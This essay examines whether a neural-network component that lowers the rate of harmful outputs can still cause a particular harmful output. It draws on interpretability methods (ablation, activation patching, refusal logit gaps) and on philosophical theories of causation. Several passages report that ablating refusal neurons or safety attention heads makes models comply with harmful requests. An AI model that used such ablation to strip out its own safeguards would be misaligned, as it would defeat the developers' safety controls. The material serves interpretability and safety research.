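# Can a Component That Lowers the Rate of Harmful Outputs Cause One? Causation and Attribution in Neural Networks

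## What it means for a component to lower the rate of a harmful output

Causal attribution in a neural network is the attempt to identify which internal parts were responsible for an output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal computation. Many results in this field concern tendencies. Researchers switch a part off, run the network on many inputs and count how often some behaviour occurs. Asking what caused one particular output is a different question. Suppose a user asks a language model how to poison someone's food without leaving a trace, and the model explains how, although it refuses nearly all such requests. Engineers then find that a part of the model that usually prevents such answers was active while the model produced this one. The part may have been too weak to stop the answer, or it may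 have helped to produce it. Knowing that it makes such answers rarer on other inputs is not enough to tell which.

### How a model turns a prompt into text

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It maps each token of the prompt to a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the two blocks in each layer of a transformer, the dominant design for language models. The attention block consists of several attention heads, each of which carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Its units are neurons, each with a single number as its activity. Both blocks add their results to a running sum called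 the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling, the vector at the end of the stack is therefore the starting vector plus the contributions of all the heads and neurons.

From the final vector at the last position the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

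so that a token whose logit is one point above another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Under greedy decoding the model takes the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and runs again, until it produces a token that marks the end. (Sampling, the usual alternative, draws each token at random according to the probabilities.) With greedy decoding chance plays no part, and a prompt has exactly one output.

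Whether a model refuses a dangerous request largely depends on the first token of its response. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), a study of the neurons behind refusals, takes the average logit of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and subtracts the average for tokens that typically open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". In three model families, the sign of this gap matched the text that followed on 94 to 100% of harmful prompts. A component that adds to the gap pushes the model toward refusal, but under greedy decoding it changes the output only if it moves the gap from negative to positive. For example, a component that adds 2 turns an answer into a refusal if the gap would otherwise be −1, but has no visible effect if the gap would otherwise be 3.

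### Components and how researchers test them

A component is any internal part whose activity researchers can change separately. It may be a neuron, an attention head, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' activities. It may also be a feature, which is a direction that a separately trained network has isolated because it seems to represent one concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons, heads and layers are all poor units for dividing up a network, partly because a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. A component that contributes to refusals may well contribute to something else too, which is one reason to expect its influence to vary from prompt to prompt.

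Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activity with another value, often zero or the component's mean over many inputs. The choice of value matters because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral state. The rest of the network then runs as before with the replacement value in place. If harmful outputs become more common, the component was lowering their rate. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that ablating a moderate number of attention heads substantially raised the rate of harmful outputs. This finding is about groups of heads, but it is good evidence that parts with a protective tendency exist.

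Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's activity with the saved value, and measures the change in the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry the identity of the landmark. Ablation would be less specific here, because it also removes any information the component contributes about the sentence's language or type.

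The direction of the copy also matters. If a researcher patches activity from a harmless prompt into a dangerous one and the refusal disappears, the component's usual activity was necessary for the refusal. If she patches activity from a dangerous prompt into a harmless one and a refusal appears, the copied activity was sufficient for it. Liu and colleagues patched 50 neurons in this second direction in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and got refusals on all six harmless prompts they tried. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model, with an ablation that acts on the network's weights. When several components each carry enough signal to flip the output, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating any one may change nothing. Researchers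 who make a claim about what a component does therefore have to say which intervention it is based on.

### Average effect and single-case effect

For an input $x$, let $Y_1(x)$ be 1 if the output is harmful when the component runs normally, and 0 if it is not. Let $Y_0(x)$ be the same for the run in which the replacement value stands in for the component's activity. The single-case effect is the difference that the component makes to this one output:

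$$\tau(x) = Y_1(x) - Y_0(x).$$

It is +1 if the output is harmful only with the component, −1 if it is harmful only without it, and 0 if the component makes no difference. The average effect over a stated set of $N$ inputs is the mean of these values, which equals the rate of harmful outputs with the component minus the rate without it:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\tau(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}Y_1(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}Y_0(x).$$

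A rate-lowering component is one for which $A$ is negative. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use the same subtraction for a single input, with any numerical measure of the output in place of $Y$, and call the result the indirect effect. Zhang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so readers comparing papers need to check the sign convention.

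Take 1,000 dangerous prompts and a model that uses greedy decoding, and run every prompt twice, once with the component and once without it. Suppose that the prompts fall into four groups:

| When the output is harmful | Prompts | With the component | Without the component | Single-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only without the component | 70 | harmless | harmful | −1 |
| Only with the component | 10 | harmful | harmless | +1 |
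| Either way | 30 | harmful | harmful | 0 |
| Never | 890 | harmless | harmless | 0 |

Without the component, 100 of the 1,000 prompts (70 + 30) give a harmful output, a rate of 10%. With it, 40 do (10 + 30), a rate of 4%. The average effect is −6 percentage points, and a developer who knew only this would be right to keep the component. But 10 of the intact model's 40 harmful outputs would not have occurred under ablation. Both results hold because the average, (10 − 70)/1,000, combines 10 prompts where the component adds a harmful output with 70 where it removes one.

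The example also shows why an investigation that starts from a harmful output gives such a different picture of the component from a safety test. The investigation covers only inputs whose outputs are harmful with the component in place, so it misses the 70 cases where the component prevents a harmful output, which are the component's whole benefit. For the inputs it covers, $Y_1(x)$ is 1 by definition, so the single-case effect can only be 0 or +1.

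A component with a single-case effect of 0 may still have changed the logits substantially, but not enough to change whether the output was harmful. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a yes-or-no measure can assign the whole effect to the one contributor that happens to push the output across the threshold, and none to others that pushed as hard. They generally prefer the difference between two logits, which registers partial contributions. However, the yes-or-no measure is the appropriate one for asking whether a harmful output occurred at all.

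Real measurements are harder to interpret than the invented example. Liu and colleagues ablated 50 neurons they had selected for their part in refusals, then ran 520 harmful requests. The form of the response changed in 80% of cases, mostly from a stock refusal to a warning that the act is illegal and unethical. Only three responses complied, all with disclaimers, so if compliance is what counts as harm, the neurons lowered its rate very little on that set. On 17 prompts about suicide, the ablation changed seven responses from unclear to a refusal, which means the intact neurons had made those responses less firm. An unclear response is not necessarily harmful, and the sample is small, but this is the opposite of the effect one would expect from neurons selected for their part in refusals. The paper also reports that the ablation produced compliance on 12 of 14 prompts that the intact model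 had refused, which is hard to reconcile with 3 in 520 unless the two tests count compliance differently. An average effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the set of inputs and the rule for calling an output harmful.

### Why a network can show what a patient cannot

Epidemiologists use the same four groups. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) defines them by how people respond to an exposure: "doomed" people fall ill either way, "causal" people only if exposed, "preventive" people only if unexposed, and "immune" people never. With the component as the exposure, the groups in the example number 30, 10, 70 and 890, respectively. In medicine, however, nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, because a patient either takes the drug or does not, and the other outcome stays unknown. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomised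 trials get round it by comparing groups of patients, which gives an average effect.

The average effect of a component does not determine how many harmful outputs depend on it. Suppose researchers could run each prompt only once, as a doctor can treat a patient only once, and found harmful rates of 4% with the component and 10% without it in two comparable sets of prompts. Let $b$ be the number of prompts per thousand that give a harmful output only with the component. Then $40 - b$ give one either way, and $60 + b$ give one only without it. Every value of $b$ from 0 to 40 fits the two rates, so anywhere from none to all of the harmful outputs that occurred with the component would not have occurred without it. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) makes the general complaint that researchers favour the average because they can estimate it, while they cannot estimate the probability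 that a treatment harms rather than helps.

Researchers don't face this obstacle with a network, because they can run the same prompt twice on identical weights and change only the one component. This works because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains, the network's internal activity and output are deterministic for a fixed input and a fixed intervention. Researchers can therefore observe both $Y_1(x)$ and $Y_0(x)$ and identify each of the 10 prompts in the example.

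The researcher has to fix the replacement value first, because an effect is always a contrast between two conditions. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example that smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and can prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Similarly, "without the component" is incomplete until the researcher specifies what replaces the component.

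### Three views of what a cause is

Even a complete list of single-case effects is not enough to determine which components were causes, because three views of what a cause is give different answers. On the probability view, in its simplest form, a cause makes its effect more probable, so a component that lowers the rate from 10% to 4% looks like a poor candidate even for the 10 outputs that depended on it. On the dependence view, which Mueller and colleagues take from the philosopher David Lewis, a component causes an output if the output would not have occurred without it. The component is then a cause of those 10 outputs, while the 30 that occur either way do not depend on it. On the path view, whether a component is a cause depends on the route by which its influence reached the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the difference with a case from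 the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives. The boulder put the hiker in danger, and he would have lived if it had never moved, but a chain of influence runs from the boulder through the ducking to his survival. For neural networks, the views disagree about components whose effect changes sign between inputs, components that push toward harm along one path and away from it along another, and random sampling, where a second run of the same prompt may give a different output.

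## The view that causal relevance is a matter of probability

On the probability view, one thing is causally relevant to another if it changes how probable the other is. Philosophers developed this view in opposition to David Hume's idea that an effect invariably follows its cause, a standard that few familiar causes meet. In *Probabilistic Causality*, Salmon gives the example of a car accident caused by a skid on a patch of ice that many other cars crossed without mishap. He regards it as a declaration of faith to insist that a complete description would reveal conditions that guaranteed the accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, anyone who accepts only causes that guarantee their effects has to suspend judgement on whether smoking causes lung cancer, despite the strong evidence that it does. Cancer begins with mutations, which may be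 partly random, so nobody knows whether smoking ever guarantees lung cancer.

The kind of evidence people have for causal claims also favours the probability view. Doctors found that smokers develop lung cancer much more often than non-smokers, but they never found conditions under which every smoker fell ill and every non-smoker stayed healthy. If causing something means making it more probable, a difference in rates is the right kind of evidence. Researchers can gather the same kind of evidence about a network by measuring how much more often harmful outputs occur without a component, even if the component does not prevent all of them.

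### Telling causes from symptoms

Write $C$ for the presence of a possible cause, $E$ for the effect, and $P(E \mid C)$ for the probability of $E$ given $C$. In the theory that the philosopher Patrick Suppes published in 1970, $C$ is a prima facie cause of $E$ if it comes earlier and

$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \text{not-}C).$$

This is the condition of probability-raising. It is too weak by itself, because a falling barometer satisfies it with respect to storms. Suppes dealt with such cases through a relation that another philosopher, Hans Reichenbach, had named screening off. A factor $F$ screens off $C$ from $E$ if $C$ makes no further difference once $F$ is given:

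$$P(E \mid C \text{ and } F) = P(E \mid F).$$

Atmospheric pressure screens off the barometer's reading from the storm. Given the pressure, the reading does not make a storm any more or less likely. For Suppes, a genuine cause is a prima facie cause that no earlier factor screens off in this way.

Correlations can also hide a real cause. In a hypothetical example from the Stanford entry, smokers exercise much more than non-smokers, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking damages it. Smokers as a group could then have less heart disease than non-smokers, and smoking would fail Suppes's first condition. But smokers would have more heart disease than non-smokers both among people who exercise and among people who do not. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

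Nancy Cartwright and later Ellery Eells therefore required researchers to hold the other relevant factors fixed. If $B_1, B_2, \dots$ are all the possible combinations of those factors, $C$ causes $E$ only if

$$P(E \mid C \text{ and } B_i) > P(E \mid \text{not-}C \text{ and } B_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The rule has an exception for factors that $C$ itself brings about. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, then smoking makes no difference among people with equal amounts of tar, and holding the tar fixed would hide its effect. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, sets out the classification that Eells built on this comparison. A factor is positive if it raises the probability of the effect in every background, negative if it lowers that probability in every background, neutral if it never changes it, and mixed otherwise.

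The words "in every background" are controversial. Suppose smoking protects carriers of a very rare gene from lung cancer. Smoking would then be a mixed factor, and the claim that smoking causes lung cancer would, strictly speaking, be false. Few people would give up the claim for that reason. A defender of Eells can answer that causal claims are about populations, so smoking causes lung cancer in people without the gene and prevents it in carriers.

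An average is more forgiving. Sober and Papineau, in *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, argue opposite sides of a debate about single events, and Elliott Sober begins by proposing a measure of how strong a causal factor is in a population. He takes the difference that $C$ makes in each background and weights it by how common the background is:

$$\sum_i \big[P(E \mid C \text{ and } B_i) - P(E \mid \text{not-}C \text{ and } B_i)\big]\, P(B_i).$$

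If each prompt counts as one background and researchers switch the component on and off themselves, this sum is the average effect $A$. In the invented example of 1,000 dangerous prompts, the component had a negative average effect, but it is mixed on Eells's classification because it prevents harm on some prompts and adds it on others.

Suppose that Harry smokes and has a heart attack. On David Papineau's account, smoking caused the attack if it raised the probability of one given everything else that was true of Harry, even if smoking would have protected somebody else. Similarly, a component that makes harmful outputs rarer on average can still cause one of them if it made that output more probable on that prompt. The simplest probability view appeared to rule this out only because it compared rates over all the prompts together.

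### Factors that make an outcome less likely

Salmon had earlier proposed a model in which a factor belongs in the explanation of an outcome if it is statistically relevant, meaning that it raises or lowers the outcome's probability. To explain why a case had a certain outcome, the researcher takes a broad class that includes the case and divides it by every statistically relevant factor. The explanation consists of the outcome's probability in each subclass and the subclass to which the case belongs.

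Suppose only two things affect whether a model answers a dangerous request: whether the user presents it as part of a story, and whether a certain component is working. The invented probabilities of a harmful output are as follows.

| Request | Component working | Component ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1% | 5% |
| Presented as part of a story | 15% | 40% |

If the model gives a harmful answer to a request in story form while the component is working, Salmon's explanation lists all four probabilities and places the case in the 15% subclass. The component belongs in the explanation even though it made the output less probable. Someone who left it out could report that requests of this kind succeed 15% of the time, but could not explain why the figure is not 40%.

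Paul Humphreys, who also defended a probabilistic theory of causation, proposed that explanations take the form "$E$ because of $A$, despite $B$", where $A$ lists the factors that raised the probability of $E$ and $B$ lists those that lowered it. Hitchcock points out that it would be misleading to explain Harry's heart attack by saying that he smoked heavily and exercised often, without adding that the exercise made it less likely. In the example above, the model produced the harmful answer because the request came in the form of a story, despite the component. "Despite" is the natural description of a rate-lowering component that was working when harm occurred. Humphreys also requires at least one factor in $A$, so an incident report that names only the safety component that failed to stop an output has not explained the output.

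Salmon and Humphreys do not really disagree about the component. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "$A$ causes $B$" can mean either that $A$ is relevant to $B$ in some way or that $A$ promotes $B$. So an engineer who calls the component causally relevant to the harmful answer and a colleague who denies that it caused the answer may both be right.

### The golf ball and the sprayed plant

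The best-known objection to the probability view is that some causes seem to make their effects less probable. Salmon quotes an example by Deborah Rosen that Suppes had discussed in his book. A golfer's shot hits the branch of a tree near the green, and the ball bounces straight into the hole. She was unlikely to do so well on this hole, and a ball that hits a branch is even less likely to go in. Yet hitting the branch in exactly that way was essential to its going in. In a later version, a ball is rolling toward the cup when a squirrel kicks it away, but it ricochets off obstacles and drops in. Sober holds that the kick caused the ball to drop in, although kicks of that kind usually keep balls out.

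Such cases can also arise without a freak accident. Salmon describes a game in which the player tosses a four-sided die, then draws a card, and wins if the card is red. Before the toss, the probability of winning is 62.5%. If the die lands on side 4, however, the player has to draw from a deck in which only 4 of the 16 cards are red, and the probability falls to 25%. A player who then draws a red card has won through an event that made winning less likely.

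In a companion case from Cartwright, a gardener sprays a healthy plant with defoliant, which makes it less likely to survive, but it survives. No one wants to say that the spraying caused it to survive, and Beebee (2004) remarks in *Chance-Changing Causal Processes* that such agreement among philosophers is rare for a thought experiment about causation.

Sober compares the two cases. In both, an event lowers the probability of an outcome, and the outcome occurs anyway. If the kick was a cause and the spraying was not, these probabilities cannot explain the difference, because the two cases have the same probabilistic structure. A transfer of energy does not explain it either, since the squirrel transferred energy to the ball and the defoliant transferred energy to the plant. Sober concludes that probabilities alone probably cannot define what caused a particular event. He says the examples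 only suggest this, because a closer look might reveal a difference in probability, though he doubts that it would.

Philosophers disagree about the kick, which weakens the argument. Beebee (1998), in *Do causes raise the chances of effects?*, found three opinions in print. Some philosophers call the kick a cause, others say the ball went in despite the kick, and Peter Menzies accepts both descriptions. Eells called the kick a cause in a 1983 paper with Sober, but had changed his mind by 1991. Papineau thinks the kick scarcely helped the ball into the cup. He compares it to a hypothetical case in which he was a fat child and became a thin man. Fat children are more likely to become fat adults, so he would be thin despite his childhood, not because of it. If he is right, the kick and the spraying should be judged the same way, and Sober's contrast between them fails.

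### Replies to the counterexamples

Defenders of the probability view can try to show that a cause did raise the probability of its effect by describing the events in more detail. The squirrel kicked the ball at a certain angle and with a certain force, and a kick exactly like that may have made the ball very likely to go in. Papineau suspects that people who call the kick a cause are tacitly imagining some such description. But Salmon considers this an ad hoc way to save the theory, and it doesn't help in his card game, because the poor deck contains only 4 red cards in 16 however precisely one describes the toss of the die.

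One can also describe the effect in more detail. Beebee imagines pushing an old lady out of the path of a bus, after which a falling brick kills her. The push made her death less probable, but it made death by that brick more probable, since without the push the brick would have missed her. The problem returns with her funeral, which would have been the same after either death and which the push also made less probable. Detailed descriptions raise a further problem for language models, because if the effect is the exact wording of a response, a component can count as a cause merely by changing the phrasing. In the larger test by Liu and colleagues, for instance, ablation usually changed the form of a response but hardly ever produced compliance. A safety investigator wants to know why the output was harmful, which requires the less detailed description.

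In his later work on single events, Eells instead followed the probability of the effect as it changed over time. For example, in a maze that Papineau designed, a walker turns left or right at each of three junctions, according to the toss of a truly random coin, and succeeds if at least two of the turns are to the right. If she goes right, left and right, her probability of success starts at 50%, rises to 75% after the first turn, falls to 50% after the second and rises to 100% after the third. In the golf example, the probability that the ball goes in falls at the kick and rises at the lucky bounce, so on Eells's account the ball goes in because of the bounce and despite the kick.

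This treats the kick and the spraying alike, but it ignores that the lucky bounce would never have happened without the kick. One could account for that by linking the steps, since the kick raised the probability of the bounce and the bounce raised the probability of the hole. David Lewis and Menzies proposed theories that use such chains. But Beebee points out that a similar chain runs from the spraying through the plant's sickly period to its recovery, so the spraying would also be a cause of the survival. A probability theory therefore makes both the kick and the spraying obstacles if it looks only at the moment of the event, and makes both of them causes if it follows the chain. Neither method gives Sober's original pair of verdicts.

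Hitchcock answers that a causal claim is incomplete until one says what the cause is being compared with. His 1993 paper uses a drug trial in which the probability of recovery is 0.2 with a placebo, 0.4 with a moderate dose and 0.9 with a strong dose. To decide whether the moderate dose promotes recovery, Suppes's condition compares it with "not a moderate dose", which lumps the placebo and the strong dose together. If equal numbers of patients receive each, their combined probability of recovery is 0.55, and the moderate dose appears to prevent recovery. It appears to promote recovery only if there are more than five placebos for every two strong doses. But the effect of a drug cannot depend on how many other people receive a placebo. Hitchcock concludes that the basic causal fact is the whole function from dose to probability of recovery, and that "promotes" and "prevents" only describe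 comparisons between points on it.

The choice of replacement value in an ablation matters in the same way. Suppose that harmful outputs occur at a rate of 10% when researchers set a feature's activity to zero, 4% at its normal activity and 1% at twice its normal activity. Normal activity then lowers the rate of harmful outputs compared with zero activity but raises it compared with doubled activity. If researchers pooled runs with different replacement values, their answer would depend on the proportion of runs using each value, as in the drug trial.

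Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, applies the idea to a golfer who slices her shot into a tree and gets a hole-in-one. Her slice caused the hole-in-one compared with not swinging at all, but compared with a clean hit, the ball went in despite the slice. This explains how both descriptions can sound right. It explains less well why people treat the squirrel and the defoliant differently, since each has a suitable contrast. The squirrel's kick made the hole more probable than if the squirrel had run off with the ball, and the single dose of defoliant made survival more probable than a double dose would have. Specifying the contrast clarifies what someone is claiming, but it doesn't explain why one comparison comes to mind more readily than another.

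Beebee denies that anything that lowers the chance of an outcome is a cause of it. She applies this to a badly hit drive that bounces off a tree into the hole, and the squirrel's kick has the same structure. In her account, two events are causally related if a process connects them. The earlier event causes the later one if it makes the later one more likely, and hinders it if it makes it less likely. She can therefore deny that the bad shot caused the hole-in-one and still hold that the two are causally related. Beebee suggests that people call such events causes because they don't know of another causal relation that fits.

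She accepts two awkward consequences of her account. Each step in a series can cause the next while the first event hinders the last, and whether an event is a cause depends partly on circumstances outside the process it started. She supposes that the defoliant strips the leaves half the time, and that the plant's chance of survival is 90% with its leaves and 20% without them. Spraying then lowers the chance from 90% to 55%. But if a leaf disease cuts the chance of survival with leaves to 10%, spraying raises the chance from 10% to 15%. The plant may lose its leaves and recover in exactly the same way in both situations, yet the spraying hinders survival in one and causes it in the other. This does not seem a serious objection, since a gardener who knew about the disease would probably say that the spraying had saved the plant. On this account, whether a component causes an output depends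 partly on what the rest of the network would have done without it.

Hitchcock and Beebee together give the probability view a reasonable defence against causes that lower the probability of their effects. It is harder to defend the view against events that raise the probability of an outcome without causing it. Hitchcock describes two gunmen who fire at a vase, each with a 50% chance of hitting it. The second gunman's shot raises the probability that the vase will break from 50% to 75%. The first bullet hits, the second misses, and the vase breaks. The second shot plainly did not cause the break. Hitchcock considers several answers and finds none of them wholly persuasive. A component that makes harmful outputs more common therefore does not necessarily cause every harmful output that occurs while it is active.

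### Confounding by the prompt

Applying Suppes's condition directly to a network's ordinary activity gives misleading results, because the prompt influences both the component and the output. Consider a feature that detects danger and helps produce refusals. It is active on dangerous prompts, which are also the prompts where harm can occur. Suppose a developer logs 10,000 prompts without intervening and finds the following.

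| Prompts | Feature | Number | Harmful outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | active | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| Dangerous | inactive | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Harmless | inactive | 9,000 | 0 | 0% |

Harmful outputs occur on 4% of the prompts where the feature is active and on about 0.1% (10 of 9,100) of those where it is not. The feature therefore passes Suppes's first test, and a developer who searched the log for features that accompany harm would find it. But among dangerous prompts, harm is less common when the feature is active. As in the example where smokers exercise more, a correlation with another factor is misleading, although here it makes a protective factor look harmful.

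Even with danger held fixed, the correlation may be spurious. The 100 dangerous prompts that the feature missed may be the best disguised ones, which could have got past the model's other defences as well. In that case the disguise, rather than the feature's inactivity, might explain the difference between 4% and 10%. Papineau notes that a background factor can produce a spurious correlation only if it is associated with the supposed cause. Medical researchers can therefore ignore the many influences on a disease that have no connection with the treatment. This principle is less helpful here, because the network computes the feature's activity from the prompt, and anything in the prompt could be associated with it.

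The obvious remedy is to hold the entire prompt fixed, but that leaves nothing to compare. On a given prompt $x$, the network always computes the same activity. If the feature is active, the probability that it is inactive on $x$ is zero, and

$$P(E \mid \text{not-}C \text{ and } x) = \frac{P(E \text{ and not-}C \mid x)}{P(\text{not-}C \mid x)}$$

requires division by zero. Sober acknowledges this limit when he says that the theory needs probabilities between 0 and 1, because deterministic relationships leave some of the relevant ones undefined. A log of the network's ordinary behaviour, however long, cannot show what would have happened on the same prompt with the feature silent.

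The remaining option is to compare probabilities under intervention. Papineau explains that random assignment works because it makes the treatment independent of every other influence, including unknown ones. Ablation goes further by using the same prompts with and without the component, so differences between prompts cannot explain a difference in the rates. The probability view can accommodate interventions if, like Beebee, we take it to compare the chance the effect had with the chance it would have had without the cause. Papineau's reasoning about averages then applies too. If the component lowers the probability of harm on average, it must lower it on at least one prompt.

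On a single prompt with greedy decoding, the two chances can only be 0 or 1, which affects what "despite" can mean. Beebee argues that one thing can hinder another only where chance plays a part, because in a deterministic world lowering an event's chance means lowering it to zero, and then the event does not occur. Her example is a damp match that lit. If the circumstances guaranteed that it would light, the remark that dampness hindered the lighting can be true only in the sense that damp matches light less often than dry ones.

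The 30 prompts that gave a harmful output with or without the component are like the damp match. The component may have lowered the logits of the harmful answer on these prompts, but the chance of a harmful output was 1 either way. The claim that the model produced these outputs despite the component is really about the other prompts, on which the component prevents harm more often than it adds it. On the 10 prompts that gave a harmful output only with the component, "despite" is wrong, because the component raised the chance of a harmful output from 0 to 1, which is the same as saying that the output would not have been harmful without it.

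## The view that a cause is what the single output depended on

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes type causality, which is general, from actual causality, which concerns particular events. He uses examples like the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer and the particular claim that David got lung cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years. The truth of one kind of claim doesn't determine the truth of the other. Smoking could cause lung cancer in general even if David's cancer came from asbestos, and a component can make harmful outputs rarer in general even if it caused one particular harmful output.

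Different decisions require different kinds of causal claim. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, points out that a government needs to know the average effect of smoking to predict whether a tobacco tax will reduce lung cancer. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to keep a component needs to know its average effect. An investigator examining one harmful output needs to know whether that output depended on the component.

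### Lewis's test

David Lewis gave the best-known account of such dependence in 1973. As Mueller quotes it, an event E depends causally on an event C when E would have occurred if C had, and would not have occurred if C had not. If both events occurred, only the second condition is in doubt. Lawyers call that condition the but-for test, and an event that passes it is a but-for cause.

It is not obvious what else would have been different if C had not occurred. Andreas and Günther (2022) explain in *Actual Causation* that Lewis did not allow counterfactuals to "backtrack" from the absence of an event to the absence of its own causes. His rule prevents us from reasoning that if a danger-detecting feature had been silent, the prompt must have been harmless, so there would have been no harmful output. That reasoning would make the feature a cause of every harmful output that follows a dangerous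 prompt.

Ablation automatically rules out backtracking. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats a neural network as a causal model in which a function computes each unit's value from the values of earlier units. A "hard intervention" replaces one of these functions with a constant, so the unit no longer responds to anything before it, while the prompt and the earlier units stay the same. With greedy decoding, a component therefore passes Lewis's test for causing a harmful output exactly when its single-case effect is +1.

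Many things count as causes under this test. A forest fire may depend on a cigarette, a drought and the oxygen in the air, and Hitchcock notes that philosophers accept all of these as causes, although a police officer and a meteorologist would pick out different ones. If a model needs a certain component to write coherent sentences, every harmful answer depends on that component, because ablating it makes the model produce gibberish. An investigator can exclude such components by checking that the ablated model gives a proper refusal rather than gibberish.

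### The probability of necessity

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, turned the but-for test into a quantity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both in fact occurred. For a component that is always present, this is

$$PN = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid Y_1 = 1),$$

the share of actual harmful outputs that would not have been harmful without the component. In the example of 1,000 prompts, 10 of the 40 harmful outputs depended on the component, so the probability of necessity is 25%.

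A companion quantity, the probability of sufficiency, is the probability that adding the cause would produce the effect in cases where both are absent. In the example, 900 outputs are harmless without the component, and adding it makes 10 of them harmful, or about 1%. But a quarter of the harmful outputs that the model actually produced depended on the component. Tian and Pearl associate necessity with specific events and sufficiency with general tendencies.

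Tian and Pearl derived the tightest bounds on the probability of necessity that the two rates allow. Let $P_1$ be the rate of harmful outputs with the component and $P_0$ the rate without it. For a component that is always present, the bounds are

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{P_1 - P_0}{P_1}\right) \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - P_0}{P_1}\right).$$

The lower bound holds because, if harmful outputs are more common with the component, at least the excess must depend on it. The upper bound holds because an output can depend on the component only if it would be harmless without it, which limits how many can depend on it. If 4% of outputs are harmful with the component and 10% without it, the two fractions are −1.5 and 22.5, so the bounds are 0 and 1. This confirms that the rates alone do not narrow the probability that a harmful output depended on the component.

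The lower bound is 0 for every rate-lowering component, because $P_1 - P_0$ is negative. The upper bound falls below 1 only if the two rates add up to more than 100%, which could happen on prompts that attackers designed to defeat the model's defences. If 60% of outputs are harmful with the component and 70% without it, only 30% are harmless without it, so at most half of the harmful outputs produced with the component depended on it.

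Courts have often held an exposure responsible for a disease if it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, a doubled risk does imply a probability of necessity of at least 50%. But the probability can also be that high when the risk is not doubled, so an exposure that falls short of the threshold may still have caused the disease. The component in the example multiplies the risk by only 0.4, and under these bounds its probability of necessity could still be anything from 0 to 1.

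Epidemiologists often treat $(P_1 - P_0)/P_1$ as the probability of causation. This is correct if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. A component that lowers the rate of harm must prevent harm on at least one prompt, so it violates monotonicity, and the formula gives an impossible probability of −150%. Assuming instead that the component never causes harm would make the probability of necessity 0, but whether it ever causes harm is what the investigator is trying to find out.

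Experimental and observational data together can show that a drug caused a death, even when a small effect in the experiment suggests that it probably did not. In Tian and Pearl's hypothetical lawsuit, Mr. A died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 people who received it died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not. Among people who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The experiment implies that 1.4% of these 2,000 people, or 28, would die without the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of them, so both users who died would have lived if they had not taken the drug. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%.

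This method requires people who go without the drug of their own accord. An attention head operates on every prompt, so a log of the model's ordinary behaviour contains no cases without it. The method in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) is easier to transfer to neural networks. It narrows the bounds by using other measurements of the cases. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 prompts are not in English, and that 8 of these give harmful outputs with the component and 1 without it. At least 7 of the 8 must then depend on the component, so the probability of necessity over all 40 harmful outputs is at least 17.5%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds by using partial knowledge of the causal structure. Such methods could help an outside auditor who cannot run the model and has access only to published rates.

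### Backups and simultaneous causes

Running a prompt with and without a component shows whether the output depended on that component, but an event can have causes it did not depend on. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Neither throw passes the but-for test, but it would be absurd to conclude that nothing caused the bottle to break.

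In a more common version, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. This is preemption, because Suzy's throw produces the effect and Billy's would have done so otherwise. Suzy clearly broke the bottle, but her throw also fails the but-for test, because the bottle would have broken without it.

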